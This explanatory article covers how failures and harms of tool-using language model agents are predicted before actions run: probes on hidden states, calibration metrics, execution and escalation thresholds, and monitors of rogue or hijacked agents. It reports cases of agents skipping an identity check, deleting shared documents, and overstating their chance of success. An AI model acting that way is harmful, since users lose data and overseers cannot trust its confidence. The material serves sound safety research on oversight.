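# Predicting failure before acting in language model agents that use tools

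## What it means to predict failure before acting

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to edit code, handle customer requests and update databases, and some of these actions cannot be undone. Predicting failure before acting means estimating, before an action executes, the chance that it will fail or cause harm. Either the agent or a separate system that monitors it can make this estimate. Depending on the estimate, a developer may let the action run, have the agent try something else, or hand the decision to a person (escalation).

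Predicting failure before acting is part of uncertainty quantification, the study of how to estimate the chance that a system is wrong. For language models, most of that work has scored single answers to single questions, after the answer was complete. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards using the score to steer the system while it is still working. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need estimates for each turn and for the whole sequence of turns, because an early mistake can affect many later steps.

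### One pass through the loop

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete the old log files in a project. The developer's application sends the model the request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text containing an identifier, the tool's name and an input holding the tool's arguments (Anthropic, *Handle tool calls*). Here the tool might be a command line and the input the command `rm -r logs/`.

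At this point the files are still there, because the model "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). The application reads the call, runs the command and sends the output back to the model. The output might be a confirmation, or an error if the folder doesn't exist. The model then writes another call or finishes with a reply to the user. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first step to the last. Papers also call it a trajectory, episode or rollout.

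A predictor can run at three points in the loop. Before the task starts, it has the request and whatever it can read without changing anything, such as the list of files. That may be enough to estimate whether the agent will complete the task. Before the model chooses each action, the predictor also has the record of the run so far, where two failed commands in a row are evidence of trouble. After the model writes a call but before the application runs it, the predictor can examine the exact command. It could look inside `logs/`, for instance, and find that the folder holds the only copy of some audit records. Later predictions can draw on more information but prevent less. A warning before the task starts can prevent the entire run, while a warning about a written call can prevent only that call and the steps after it.

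A guard is a separate program or model that inspects a tool call after the agent writes it and before it runs, and can block it. Anthropic runs web search and some other tools on its own servers, and the developer's application usually sees those calls only after the result exists, so the provider has to run any guard on them. OpenAI advises developers to expect several calls in one response, so a guard that judges each call alone may miss what they do in combination.

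### A wrong action, a failed task and harm

"Failure" can mean a wrong action, a failed task or harm, and each needs a separate prediction. An action is wrong when it does not do what the task requires at that point, for example because a file name is misspelled. A task fails when the run ends without the result the user asked for. Harm is damage to something people care about, such as lost data, misspent money or exposed private information, and it can occur whether or not the task succeeds.

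A misspelled search query usually does no harm, because the agent gets an empty result, corrects the spelling and completes the task. But a correct call can do serious harm. If a user asks for the deletion of `logs/` and the agent deletes exactly that folder, a colleague can lose the audit records. An agent can also fail a task harmlessly by reading a few files and giving up.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives two further examples. In the first, an airline's agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. No harm results because the caller is the account holder, but the same shortcut would admit anyone who guessed a reference. In the second, two file management agents each complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other twice deletes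 documents permanently from a shared drive and once overwrites a configuration file that takes engineers hours to rebuild. Even a perfect forecast of task failure would show the same failure rate for both agents. Evidence that a method predicts failed tasks is therefore weak evidence that it predicts harm, so each experiment's results need to be interpreted in terms of the outcome it tried to predict.

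How much harm a missed prediction does depends largely on whether anyone can reverse the action. *POLAR* (2026), which presents a method for blocking risky tool calls, counts a call as irreversible if nobody can undo it or compensate for it afterwards. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts actions that can be compensated for only at a prohibitive cost. It distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which software can restore only in part. For example, removing a sent e-mail from the agent's context does not unsend it.

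*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives the most detailed account, setting three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever the agent acts for must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A private file edit with a saved copy can meet all three conditions, but a public message cannot, even if the agent deletes it quickly, because people may have read it. Databases produce less obvious cases. In one of the paper's experiments, undoing the creation of a table left an empty internal bookkeeping table behind. In others, somebody had added a row to the new table before the undo, so removing the table returned the database to its starting state but destroyed that person's work.

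Waghmare and Sufi judge a tool call's reversibility by assuming that the call succeeds as requested, and they treat reversibility separately from severity, permission and the model's confidence. Reversibility therefore affects the consequences of a failure but doesn't predict whether one will occur. It is also hard to judge. Their draft registry sorts 536 tools into five classes. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample, working largely from AI-proposed ratings, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the rest were stricter. Much of the disagreement was about who might have observed a change and who could repair it, which a tool's name and description may not reveal.

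### Signals that a predictor can use

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates using the preceding text. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state, or activation. The hidden state at the last token of a tool call depends on the request, the run so far and the call itself, so it may contain information about a coming failure that is absent from the model's text. Reading it requires access to the model's internals, which companies selling closed models do not normally provide.

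A probe is a small classifier that turns a hidden state into a prediction. Researchers save the hidden state at a chosen moment in many runs, label each with what happened next, and fit a formula, often little more than a weighted sum, that separates failures from successes. Training the probe does not change the model. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) went further by attaching an extra output to the model and retraining the whole model with it, which can create a signal that was not there before. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it when choosing an action.

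Verbal confidence is the probability of success that a model states when asked, for example "85%". The method works with any model and takes little extra computation. But the number is generated text like the rest of the output, and nothing in the procedure makes it match the agent's actual success rate. Oh and colleagues warn that an agent's growing and often noisy context tends to inflate these estimates.

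Before writing each token, a model computes a probability for every token it could write next. A low probability on the folder name in a deletion command may mean that another folder was nearly as likely. But a low probability doesn't always signal a problem, since two commands can do the same job in different words, and averaging over a long call can hide one doubtful argument among many routine tokens. Kadavath and colleagues avoided part of this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it was true or false, and measuring the probability of "true". Oh and colleagues note that many of the strongest models do not consistently expose these probabilities. Without them, one can sample the same step several times and measure how often the results agree, though the extra computation adds up over a long run.

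### Scoring a predictor

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks, and a predictor estimates each task's risk of failure in advance. Three of the attempts fail and two succeed.

| Run | Predicted risk of failure | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | failed | 0.01 |
| B | 0.6 | failed | 0.16 |
| C | 0.3 | failed | 0.49 |
| D | 0.5 | succeeded | 0.25 |
| E | 0.2 | succeeded | 0.04 |

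The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. If runs A, B and C fail and runs D and E succeed, there are six pairs of a failure and a success. A and B each score above both D and E, which gives four correct pairs. C scores above E but below D, which adds one correct pair and one wrong one. The AUROC is therefore five out of six, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a correct pair. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

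AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it would stay at 0.83 if the predictor halved all five. Researchers may form pairs from a pool of runs of many tasks or only from runs of the same task, and a predictor with a high pooled AUROC may do much worse within a task.

Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. A predictor is calibrated if things given a 20% risk fail about 20% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarises the departures from this. Researchers sort predictions into bins by their stated probability, take the gap between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

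ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N the total, f_b the observed frequency and p_b the average prediction. For example, suppose a predictor gives 80 of 100 tool calls a 10% risk of failure and the other 20 a 70% risk. If 16 of the 80 fail (20%) and 10 of the 20 fail (50%), the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies are 0.10 and 0.20, and the ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12.

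A predictor can easily have a low ECE without distinguishing runs that fail from runs that succeed. In the five-run example, the base rate of failure (the share of runs that fail) is 0.6. A predictor that always outputs 0.6 has an ECE of zero on these runs, but it is useless for deciding which run to stop because every pair of runs is tied, giving an AUROC of 0.5.

The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0, so lower is better. The predictor in the table scores 0.19, a constant prediction of 0.6 scores 0.24, and a constant 0.5 always scores 0.25. Rabanser and colleagues compare a code review agent that reports 70% confidence in every review with one that reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If 70% of the reviews are right, the constant agent has an ECE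 of zero and the informative agent an ECE of 0.125. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore favor the wrong agent, but the Brier scores, 0.21 for the constant agent and about 0.03 for the informative one, rank them correctly.

The Brier score can mislead when failures are rare. If one call in a hundred destroys data, a predictor that always gives a 1% chance of failure scores about 0.01, close to a perfect 0, without ever singling out the dangerous call. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem when failures were common. Their small models were wrong so often on programming tasks that a good Brier score took almost no skill. The score is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. Rabanser and colleagues also reverse the usual scale by subtracting both ECE and the Brier score from 1, so that higher values are better.

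### From "I know" to "I succeed"

Research on agents took its central question from work on question answering. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 and found that the probabilities these models gave their answers were poorly calibrated. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported better calibration with larger models. They distinguished two probabilities. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer.

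To train the P(IK) estimate, the researchers had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and used the share of correct answers as the target. On new trivia questions, their largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864. On other kinds of task, the same trained model's AUROC ranged from 0.606 for completing passages of text to 0.928 for arithmetic, and its calibration was often poor. The estimate did respond to new information. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

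P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether the model itself can answer it. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models trained on different data, using only questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. Each model gave slightly higher estimates on the questions it got right, 0.463 against 0.408 for one and 0.477 against 0.409 for the other. Some of the signal was specific to the model, but much of it probably reflected general difficulty.

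Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended the question to agents, replacing "I know" with "I succeed". Their P(IS) is the probability that an agent built on a given model will complete a given task, given the information available at the time of the estimate. They collected estimates at three stages of programming tasks. Before the attempt, the estimating agent could read the code but not run or change it. During the attempt it also saw the steps taken so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change to the code. They found the models overconfident. P(IS) refers to the outcome of the whole task, so a high value doesn't rule out harmful steps along the way, such as deleting the wrong folder while fixing a bug.

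## When a prediction should stop an action

Whether an agent should run a tool call depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on how likely the call is to be correct. With an estimated 90% chance of being correct, a web search is sensible to run, but deleting a folder that has no backup probably isn't, because a wrong deletion would do far more harm. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, combines the probability of a mistake with the harm it would do to give a rule for acting.

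### The execution threshold

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, give such a rule for tool calls. Once a model has written a call, the agent can execute it or withhold it, and the call can be correct or incorrect. Each of the four outcomes has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is for the user:

- tp (true positive): the agent executes a correct call.
- fp (false positive): the agent executes an incorrect call.
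- tn (true negative): the agent withholds an incorrect call.
- fn (false negative): the agent withholds a correct call.

If a positive is a prediction that the action will succeed, a true positive has positive value and a false positive has negative value, perhaps hugely so. True and false negatives usually have values close to zero, because the agent doesn't act and only wastes some time.

Suppose the call has probability p of being correct. Executing it has an expected utility of p × tp + (1 − p) × fp, and withholding it has an expected utility of p × fn + (1 − p) × tn. Executing is better when

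p × (tp − fn) > (1 − p) × (tn − fp)

The left side is the benefit of running a correct call, weighted by the chance that the call is correct. The right side is the benefit of stopping an incorrect one, weighted by the chance that it is incorrect. Solving for p gives the execution threshold:

p > (tn − fp) / ((tp − fn) + (tn − fp))

Only the ratio between the two benefits affects the threshold, so the unit of measurement is arbitrary. Subramani and colleagues set tp to 1 and both tn and fn to 0. If L is the loss from executing a wrong call (so that fp = −L), the threshold becomes L / (1 + L). They work with three levels of risk:

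| Risk level | Loss from a wrong call (L) | Execute if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/9 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 1 | 0.5 |
| High | 9 | 0.9 |

When failure would do little harm, the agent should run even a call that will probably fail, such as a search that it can easily repeat. As the potential harm grows, the probability of success that the agent should require before acting approaches 1. If failure would do 999 times as much harm as success would do good, the probability of success must be above 0.999. Estimates in that range are hard to verify, since a developer would need thousands of past calls with similar estimates to tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 500.

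The threshold depends on the consequences of acting or not acting, not on the model, so the same agent needs different thresholds for different tools, and sometimes for the same tool with different arguments. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) applies the rule to question answering, but starts with the threshold τ and derives the rewards and penalties from it. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer scores −τ, and declining to answer scores 0. At a threshold of 0.85, the penalty for a wrong answer is about 5.7 times the reward for a correct one.

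Models do not reliably apply such a rule themselves. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering hard questions, and getting them wrong, even when the penalty for an error far outweighed the reward. This is a reason to have separate software compare the estimate with the threshold.

### Expected tool-calling utility

The same rule can also be used to score predictors by the decisions they lead to. Subramani and colleagues introduced expected tool-calling utility, the average utility per call when an agent executes exactly the calls whose estimated probability of being correct exceeds the threshold. A correct call that runs adds 1, a wrong call that runs subtracts L, and a withheld call adds 0.

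For example, suppose a model writes 100 calls and 70 of them are correct. Predictor A gives every call a 70% chance of being correct. Predictor B gives 50 of the calls a 96% chance, and 48 of those are correct. It gives the other 50 a 44% chance, and 22 of those are correct. Both predictors are perfectly calibrated, but they lead to different decisions:

| Policy | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
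|---|---|---|---|
| Execute every call | 0.67 | 0.40 | −2.00 |
| Follow predictor A | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Follow predictor B | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Execute only the correct calls | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At low risk, the predictors add nothing because executing every call is already close to the best policy. At high risk, the only option with predictor A is to withhold every call, while predictor B identifies 50 calls worth running. To compare predictors without choosing a risk level, Subramani and colleagues average the utility over 999 thresholds, from 0.001 to 0.999. In their experiments, using raw token probabilities to decide which calls to run at high risk was worse than running none.

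### Asking a person

So far the agent has had two options, but it may also be able to escalate. Suppose it can ask a person who always supplies the right action, at a cost c for the person's time and the delay. Asking is then worth 1 − c, however likely the agent is to be right. Acting alone is worth p − L × (1 − p), which is the better choice when

p > 1 − c / (1 + L)

With L = 9 and c = 0.2, asking has an expected utility of 0.8, which raises the threshold for acting alone from 0.9 to 0.98. Running a call with a 95% chance of being correct has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent should ask if a person is available and run the call otherwise. If c exceeds 1, dropping the call is better than asking, and the threshold returns to 0.9.

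DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove an equivalent result. Their threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for asking to the penalty for an error. In the example, the penalty for an error is 10, the difference between gaining 1 and losing 9. They also show how a constant bias in the estimates shifts the threshold. An agent that overestimates its chances by 5 percentage points would act alone when its true probability of success is at least 0.93, instead of 0.98. At 0.93, acting alone is worth 0.3 and asking is worth 0.8, so the bias loses 0.5 on that call.

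Models differ widely in when they escalate by default, so a developer who relies on the default accepts a threshold that nobody chose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. For two other models, the fitted escalation rate was still above half at 100% accuracy.

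These calculations assume that the person is never wrong. Suppose instead that the person is right with probability q, and that the person's mistakes cost as much as the agent's. Asking is then worth q − L × (1 − q) − c, and acting alone is better than asking when

p > q − c / (1 + L)

If the person is right 95% of the time, the threshold for acting alone falls from 0.98 to 0.93. If the person is right 92% of the time (q = 0.92), asking is worth exactly 0, the same as doing nothing. If the person is less accurate than that, the agent should not ask. It should act if its own probability exceeds 0.9 and otherwise drop the call.

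The relevant q is the person's accuracy on the case at hand, which may be far from their average. Someone who reliably spots a wrong refund may be poor at judging a database command. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) showed how to train a classifier to decide case by case whether to defer to an expert, by adding "defer" to its possible answers.

A person's accuracy also changes over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases early in the morning but 72% late in the morning. Mou and colleagues base the decision to defer on the expert's recent record. However, the system can observe the expert's accuracy only on the cases it sends to the expert, so its information becomes outdated when it stops sending them.

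### When equal risks need different responses

A single risk threshold for stopping an agent works only if the alternative to continuing is about equally useful whenever the risk is the same. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue that this condition often doesn't hold for agents. They describe two runs with the same high chance of failure. A more capable system could take over the first and complete the task, but nobody can complete the second any more. The best response is to hand over the first run and quit the second, but a risk threshold can't produce both decisions because the two runs have the same risk score.

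Zhang and colleagues replayed agents to chosen points in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents act through text. From each point they tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. Among the points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Recalibration could not separate the two groups, because it changes the scores without changing their order. Whether to intervene depends on how much the intervention would improve the expected result. Intervening can also make the result worse. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that interrupting agents that usually succeed made them succeed less often.

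The benefit of an intervention also depends on its timing. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) compare escalation to the problem of deciding when to stop waiting. Letting the agent take a few more steps may show whether it needs help, but one of those steps may be irreversible.

### When harmful actions are rare

Most actions by a deployed agent do no harm, so even a good detector's alarms are unreliable. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless actions. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

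Published figures can look much better because failures make up a far larger share of test sets. *StepShield* (2026), which tests detectors of rogue agents, reports that about 60% of its best detector's alarms were real. That detector caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others, much like the detector in the example. But 8.1% of the test runs were rogue. If 1 in 1,000 runs were rogue, only 1.7% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

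A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. When 2% of runs were attacks, 7.6% of its alarms were real. When 0.1% of runs were attacks, only 0.4% of its alarms were real, or one in 250. The results also depended on which harmless runs were in the test, because the detectors flagged some kinds much more often than others.

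A useless monitor can get a respectable score on a balanced test set. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) pairs ethical runs with unethical ones and scores monitors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unethical runs that the monitor catches. The smallest model tested scored 0.667 in all five subject areas, the same score a monitor would get by flagging every run. If only 1 run in 1,000 were unethical, flagging every run would score 0.002.

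Even so, a detector whose alarms are mostly false can be worth using if the harm is large enough. Suppose again that each review uses up 0.2 times the value of a successful action and the reviewer is always right. If 1.8% of alarms are real, reviewing each flagged action is worthwhile when a harmful action does damage greater than about 10 times the value of a successful one. Without the detector, reviewing every action would be worthwhile only if the damage were more than 199 times that value. Reviewing becomes less worthwhile if reviewers grow inattentive, which is a real danger when they see 55 false alarms for every true one.

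### Small errors over a long run

An agent that is very reliable at each step can still be unreliable over a whole run. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, the chance that all 50 steps of a run succeed is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. For the run to have a 90% chance of success, each step would need to succeed with probability of about 0.998.

This calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent and that a single failure ruins the run. Lin and colleagues use a coin to show how the first assumption can mislead. In their example, a run has two steps that each succeed half the time, so multiplying gives a 0.25 chance of success. If both steps succeed when the same coin toss lands heads, the run succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the run never succeeds. The estimate for each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so good estimates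 for single steps do not guarantee a good estimate for the run.

One misread instruction can spoil many steps, so failures may cluster in some runs while others go smoothly throughout. When this happens, multiplying the success rates of individual steps makes the agent look less reliable than it is. Lin and colleagues observed this in ALFWorld, where the product understated the chance of an error-free run at every length beyond a few steps. An exact calculation would multiply each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Those chances are harder to estimate because fewer runs remain error-free at later steps.

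The second assumption fails because agents can recover from mistakes. An agent that opens the wrong file can notice and open the right one. If the agent in the example repaired 80% of its mistakes, only 0.2% of its steps would contain a lasting error, and its chance of completing 50 steps would be about 0.90 instead of 0.61. An agent can't undo an irreversible action, so predictions are most useful just before those actions, and a high error rate at other steps may matter little.

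False alarms accumulate over a run. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) set a detector to flag about 5% of an agent's harmless calls, and 59% of runs had at least one of these false alarms. The share would have been 69% if the flags had been independent, but they clustered in the same runs. If each flag sends one call to a reviewer, the 5% rate describes the reviewer's workload. If a flag halts the agent, the developer needs to know the share of runs with any flag, because a 5% rate per call would halt most runs.

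### Step-level and run-level uncertainty

Oh and colleagues give a more general account of how uncertainty builds up. They measure it with quantities such as entropy, which is zero when only one outcome is possible and increases as more outcomes become likely. An agent choosing between four equally likely commands has an entropy of 2 bits, for example. In their model, each turn consists of an action by the agent, an observation (the reply from a tool or user) and an updated state, which includes the record of the run and the contents of any database. Step-level uncertainty is the uncertainty of one turn, given what came before. Run-level uncertainty is that of the whole sequence:

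U(run) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σ [ U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ) ]

Here E₀ is the task specification and O₀ is the user's first request, while Aᵢ, Oᵢ and Eᵢ are the action, observation and state at turn i. The vertical bar means "given". The run's uncertainty is the uncertainty of the starting point plus the uncertainty of each action and observation. The steps don't have to be independent, because each term already accounts for the earlier turns.

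Most practical scores simplify this by leaving out the request and the replies and combining only the uncertainties of the actions. *Last Step Matters* (2026) lists three possible ways to combine them: the average, the last value, and an average weighted towards the end. Averaging can hide the one step that matters. Suppose an agent takes 19 steps with complete certainty and one step in which it is equally likely to delete any of four folders. The average is 0.1 bits, the same as for a run in which every step has 0.1 bits of uncertainty from a trivial choice of wording.

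Averaging also ignores what the actions do. Looking up a customer's record can settle a question that would otherwise make every later step uncertain, but an average gives the lookup the same weight as any other step. Oh and colleagues tracked average uncertainty on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. The average failed to separate successful runs from failed ones. In the telecom tasks, it fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than successful ones, so an agent can become more certain while pursuing the wrong plan. On the same benchmark, *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) found that the best fixed way of combining the steps had an average AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

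Even a perfect measure of entropy would not be a probability of failure. High entropy, like a low token probability, may only mean that several commands would work equally well, while an agent that assigns a high probability to the wrong command has low entropy and a high risk of failure. A developer therefore has to convert entropy into an estimate of p before comparing it with the execution threshold, for instance by checking how often past calls with similar entropy were correct.

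### Ambiguous requests and lack of ability

The same chance of failure can need different remedies depending on its cause. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete "old" log files, which could mean files older than 30 days or older than 90. The agent can carry out either request correctly but has only a 50% chance of choosing the one the user meant. Now suppose the user specifies 90 days, but the agent has only a 50% chance of writing a command that selects the right files. Asking the user what they want solves only the first problem.

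Asking the user helps when a request is ambiguous, but not when the agent lacks the ability to carry it out. Suppose a correct deletion has a utility of 1, a wrong deletion −9, and a question −0.2, and the agent carries out a clear request correctly 99% of the time. In the ambiguous case, asking raises p, the probability that the call is correct, from 0.5 to 0.99, and the expected utility is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. When the agent lacks the ability, p is still 0.5 after the answer, so the agent should drop the call and ends with a utility of −0.2. In general, a question has value only if its answer could change what the agent does. A user who clarifies a request also differs from a person who always supplies the right action, because the user may know which files to delete without knowing how to write the command.

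Lin and colleagues relate this to an older distinction in statistics. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the task itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. They recommend that an agent ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and look up information or hand over the decision when it lacks knowledge. The distinction is less clear for agents, because ambiguity that a model cannot resolve alone disappears once the user answers a question. Some uncertainty is also about the state of the world, such as whether a folder holds the only copy of a file, and the agent can often resolve it by checking, without asking anyone.

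A single confidence score cannot show which remedy an agent needs. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the model report two scores at each step, its confidence that the chosen action will help, given its current understanding of the task, and its uncertainty about whether the user has fully specified the goal. With a request such as "find me a shirt", which gives no size or color, this uncertainty should be high even if the agent is good at shopping. When the uncertainty passes a set threshold, software replaces the planned action with a question to the user. Low confidence in the action alone does not trigger a question. The model reports both scores itself, so an agent that overlooks an ambiguity will go ahead without asking.

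## Experiments that read a model's internal activations before a tool call

A model's hidden states may carry some sign of a problem even when its output doesn't mention it. Researchers have trained probes on hidden states to predict whether a coming tool call will be wrong, whether the task needs a tool, what kind of action the request involves, and whether the model is about to call a tool. Only the first directly predicts failure, but the others matter because an agent can also fail by skipping a call it needs or making one it doesn't.

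### Comparing drafts from every layer

Subramani and colleagues call their method MICE, for model-internal confidence estimators. It starts from a guess about how a model arrives at its output. A call that takes shape gradually over the later layers may deserve more trust than one that changes sharply in the last few, even if the final token probabilities are the same. MICE turns this idea into a probability in four steps:

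1. The model writes the tool call as usual, choosing the most probable token each time.
2. Software extracts a draft of the same call from every earlier layer. It multiplies the layer's hidden states by the matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer to score the vocabulary, and takes the highest-scoring token at each position. This technique is known as the logit lens.
3. A second language model rates how similar each draft is to the final call.
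4. A classifier takes these similarities, together with the raw confidence (the product of the probabilities of the call's tokens, leaving out fixed formatting), and outputs the probability that the call is correct.

When Llama 3 8B was asked about the chance of rain in Sydney over five days, the drafts from layers 5 and 15 were gibberish. Layer 25 gave fragments of the question, and layer 31 gave most of a call to a tool named "weather". Only the last layer, 32, gave the tool's full name, `forecast_weather`.

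Subramani and colleagues tested MICE on synthetic English requests for 50 APIs (interfaces for using a program's functions). They trained the classifier on 1,500 examples, chose its settings on another 750 and tested it on 750 more. A call counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference call. They compared MICE with the raw confidence alone and with two recalibrated versions of it, which replace each confidence value with the share of correct calls among training calls with similar confidence. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, in that order. The calibration error is a smoothed form of ECE, and the MICE row uses a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees.

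| Estimator | Calibration error | Utility at medium risk | Utility at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.184, 0.229, 0.312 | 0.015, −0.129, −0.209 | −0.323, −0.579, −1.528 |
| Recalibrated (histogram) | 0.041, 0.050, 0.036 | 0.033, 0.017, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000, 0.000 |
| Recalibrated (kernel regression) | 0.039, 0.032, 0.027 | 0.027, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000, 0.000 |
| MICE | 0.040, 0.032, 0.041 | 0.100, 0.072, 0.071 | 0.024, 0.023, 0.013 |

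Recalibration alone fixed the calibration error, and using the hidden states did not reduce it further. The hidden states did help separate correct calls from wrong ones. At high risk, the recalibrated estimators scored zero, no better than withholding every call, while MICE identified a few calls worth running. Its advantage there was statistically significant for the two 8B models but not for the 3B model.

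The gain was small, however. A utility of 0.024 over 750 calls equals 18 correct calls. Judging by the low-risk scores, Llama 3 8B got about 42% of its calls right, so a perfect predictor would have scored about 0.42. MICE also relied heavily on raw confidence, which was roughly three times as important to the random forest as any other input. With logistic regression, a simpler classifier, raw confidence alone did about as well as the full set of inputs.

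MICE also did worse on tools missing from its training data. When the researchers trained it on 49 APIs and tested it on the fiftieth, repeating this for each API, its results fell to the level of the recalibrated estimators. At high risk, the random forest's utility was slightly below zero for all three models. A developer who adds a tool therefore needs examples of its use before relying on the estimates. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes a successor, ACUTE, which extends the approach to other model families and tasks.

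### Probing the finished call

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, use a model's hidden states to estimate the probability that a tool call is wrong. They take three vectors from the last layer: the state at the first token of the tool's name, the average state over the argument tokens, and the state at the closing bracket. They join these vectors end to end and feed the result to a small neural network, which outputs the probability. The model already computes these states while writing the call, so the check adds almost no delay.

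To make the labels, the researchers took recorded conversations from a public dataset, removed the reference call from each and had the model write its own. A call counted as wrong if it named a different tool from the reference call, or if its arguments still differed after software put them into a standard form. The researchers collected 2,411 calls per model from five agents, which handled arithmetic, personal finance, health, sustainability and online shopping.

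They compared the probe with two methods that run the agent three times on the same request and check whether the resulting calls agree. The table shows the better of the two for each model. The values in the column for always guessing "correct" follow from the share of wrong calls in the data.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of calls that were wrong | 24% | 43% | 17% |
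| Accuracy of always guessing "correct" | 76% | 57% | 83% |
| Accuracy of the probe | 86% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy of repeated sampling | 95% | 93.5% | 94% |
| Wrong calls caught by the probe | 53% | 61% | 62% |
| Wrong calls caught by repeated sampling | 79% | 73% | 45% |

Repeated sampling was more accurate than the probe for every model, and almost all the calls it flagged were wrong. Healy and colleagues say it takes five times the computation, so the probe's main advantage is speed. For Qwen 7B, the probe was less accurate than always guessing "correct", and only 34% of the calls it flagged were wrong, though it caught more wrong calls than repeated sampling. Healy and colleagues conclude that the probe has higher recall (the share of wrong calls caught) than repeated sampling for all three models. But the recall of 0.86 they give for GPT-OSS-20B in this comparison is an average over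 correct and wrong calls, and the recall for wrong calls alone is 0.53.

The exact figures are uncertain for two reasons. The detailed results for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama cover all 2,411 calls, but the researchers say they used 60% of the data for training, so the results may include calls the probe had already seen. The sampling figures for Llama are also consistent only with a set in which at most about 24% of calls are wrong, not 43%. With 43% wrong calls and the same detection rate, sampling would have an accuracy of about 89%, still well above the probe's 73%.

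The probe seems to work about equally well wherever it reads. On Qwen 7B, accuracy stayed between 73.9% and 74.6%, with an AUROC of about 0.72, across ten ways of summarising the hidden states, including using the last token alone. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses the simplest version, a linear probe on the last token of the call.

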